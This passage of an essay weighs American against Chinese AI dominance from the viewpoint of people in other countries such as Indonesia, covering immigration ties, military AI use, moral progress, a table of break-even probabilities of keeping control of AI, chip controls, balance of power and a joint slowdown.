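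Another commenter suggested that Chinese dominance might be less intrusive. Americans tend to believe that democracy is right for everyone, so an AI with American values might treat a distant dictatorship as a problem to solve. An AI with Chinese values might treat Confucian ideas as suited to China and leave foreigners to their own ways, but it would then be less helpful to anyone suffering under a local tyrant. This contrast is too neat, though, because Beijing has been less willing to leave China's neighbours alone. Chinese models also spread some of the Communist Party's views abroad. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did.

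Immigration gives people in other countries a connection to American power that they lack with Chinese power. About one in seven people in the United States was born abroad, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in mainland China. American voters with relatives in Lagos or Manila may object when the US government harms people there. But immigrants can also push for harsher policies, as many Cuban Americans have done by supporting the embargo on Cuba. The connection is weaker for countries such as Indonesia, from which few Americans come.

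AI has already played a part in how the United States treats foreigners in war. The Future of Life Institute describes AI-assisted targeting in the American campaign against Iran and a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. When interviewers asked Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a role, he said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Neither answer would do much to reassure Iranians. The interview does show that American journalists can question the head of an AI company about foreign deaths, although he could tell them little.

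### Moral and political correction

A non-American contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has written one of the more careful comparisons of the two long-term futures. The contributor judges outcomes mainly by how well people's lives go, and thinks a Chinese-led future would be tolerable by that standard, because a party that nobody could overthrow might have less need to police speech, and AI might help central planners avoid disasters such as the famine of 1958–61. The contributor still favours an American lead, expecting an open society to keep making moral progress, for example by taking the suffering of animals or digital minds seriously. Without that progress, the future might be pleasant but still miss most of the good it could have contained.

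The hope that rulers will relax once they are secure is doubtful, as the essay partly concedes. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by 1929, and his Great Terror came eight years later. The essay also gives little weight to today's persecuted minorities because far more people may live in the future. But how a government treats minorities now is evidence of how it would treat unpopular groups later, including digital minds if they exist.

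The West's moral record is too mixed to support the essay's conclusion. Western countries produced movements against slavery and for women's rights, but also the transatlantic slave trade, and the United States still keeps billions of animals in factory farms. Any advantage open societies have also doesn't seem to come from Western culture as such. The essay cites Taiwan, and a commenter in the earlier discussion cites Christian Welzel's 2011 analysis of surveys from 87 countries, which found that support for personal freedom and equality depended much more on education and access to knowledge than on whether people lived in Asia.

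Autocracies can also correct terrible mistakes. Mao's successors abandoned much of his economic policy, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty, but the change had to wait until he died in 1976. His successors also introduced the one-child policy, which lasted about 35 years even though forced abortions and sterilisations made it hated. Americans can replace a president sooner, as long as the country remains democratic.

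### How the verdict changes

This comparison depends mostly on assumptions about how likely people are to lose control of AI, how long the winner's form of government will last, and how much worse an autocratic future would be.

Suppose that losing control of AI is worth 0, and that a controlled AI is worth 1 if the dominant country is a democracy when its values become locked in. If the country is an autocracy at that point, a controlled AI is worth either 0.7 or 0.3. The chance that each country is a democracy by then comes from the invented rates of change used earlier.

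The table shows how likely China must be to keep control of its AI for a Chinese lead to be as good as an American one.

| Years until lock-in | US keeps control 60% of the time, autocracy worth 0.7 | US 60%, autocracy 0.3 | US 95%, autocracy 0.7 | US 95%, autocracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 50 | 71% | 96% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 200 | 61% | 63% | 97% | 99% |

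If the United States would almost certainly keep control, no amount of Chinese caution could make up for the difference in government unless lock-in were very far off. If American control is doubtful, Shih's argument matters much more. With lock-in fifty years away and an autocratic future worth 0.7, China would need to be only 11 percentage points more likely than the United States to keep control. In 2026, a LessWrong contributor who took his argument seriously went from assuming that the United States should win to being ambivalent. But nobody has shown that China is any more likely to keep control. If it isn't, an American lead is better throughout the table.

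Someone who cares only about comfort and safety might choose 0.7 for an autocratic future. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would choose a lower number. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor would also choose a lower number, because of the lost moral progress. An Indonesian who values democracy for its own sake should also ask which dominant country would be more likely to let Indonesia govern itself.

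### Whether it is a false choice

People who find both prospects frightening often complain that nobody should have to pick one. A commenter in the forum discussion made this complaint more precise, arguing that hardly anyone ever decides between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. The commenter said a real decision is more likely to affect whether China gets AGI three to six months or six to twelve months after the United States.

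A policy can make American dominance more likely without doing much to prevent Chinese dominance. The earlier example put an Indonesian's risk of serious abuse at about 13% under American dominance, 26% under Chinese dominance and 5% under a balance of power. If, without stricter chip controls, the chances of these outcomes are 30%, 5% and 65%, her overall risk is about 8.5%. If the controls change those chances to 45%, 3% and 52%, her risk rises to about 9.2%, so she is worse off even though she would rather live under American dominance than Chinese.

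With these numbers, the controls would help her only if they lowered the probability of Chinese dominance by at least about two percentage points for every five points they added to the probability of American dominance. Chip controls could also affect safety directly. Several people the Asia Society spoke to in China argued that a chip shortage leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in getting more chips, but the effect is plausible.

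Under a balance of power, two countries with superintelligence might fight each other, and each could repress its own people. In this example, American dominance would be safer for the Indonesian if a balance added more than about an 8% risk of a war as bad for her as serious abuse, which is not a high threshold. But the attempt to win dominance could also start a war, so it would be unfair to count that risk only against the balance.

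Joint control by the United States and China would remove much of the reason to race, and each country could stop the other from using the AI alone. But it would protect other countries only if they shared in it, and could otherwise leave them worse off than a balance of power between the two. Together, the two governments would have a decisive advantage over Indonesia, for example, that neither had separately, and Indonesia could no longer turn to one for help against the other.

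A joint slowdown would require less of both countries, and support for one has grown since Sam Altman wrote in 2024 that there was no third option. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each would stop only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None has settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.
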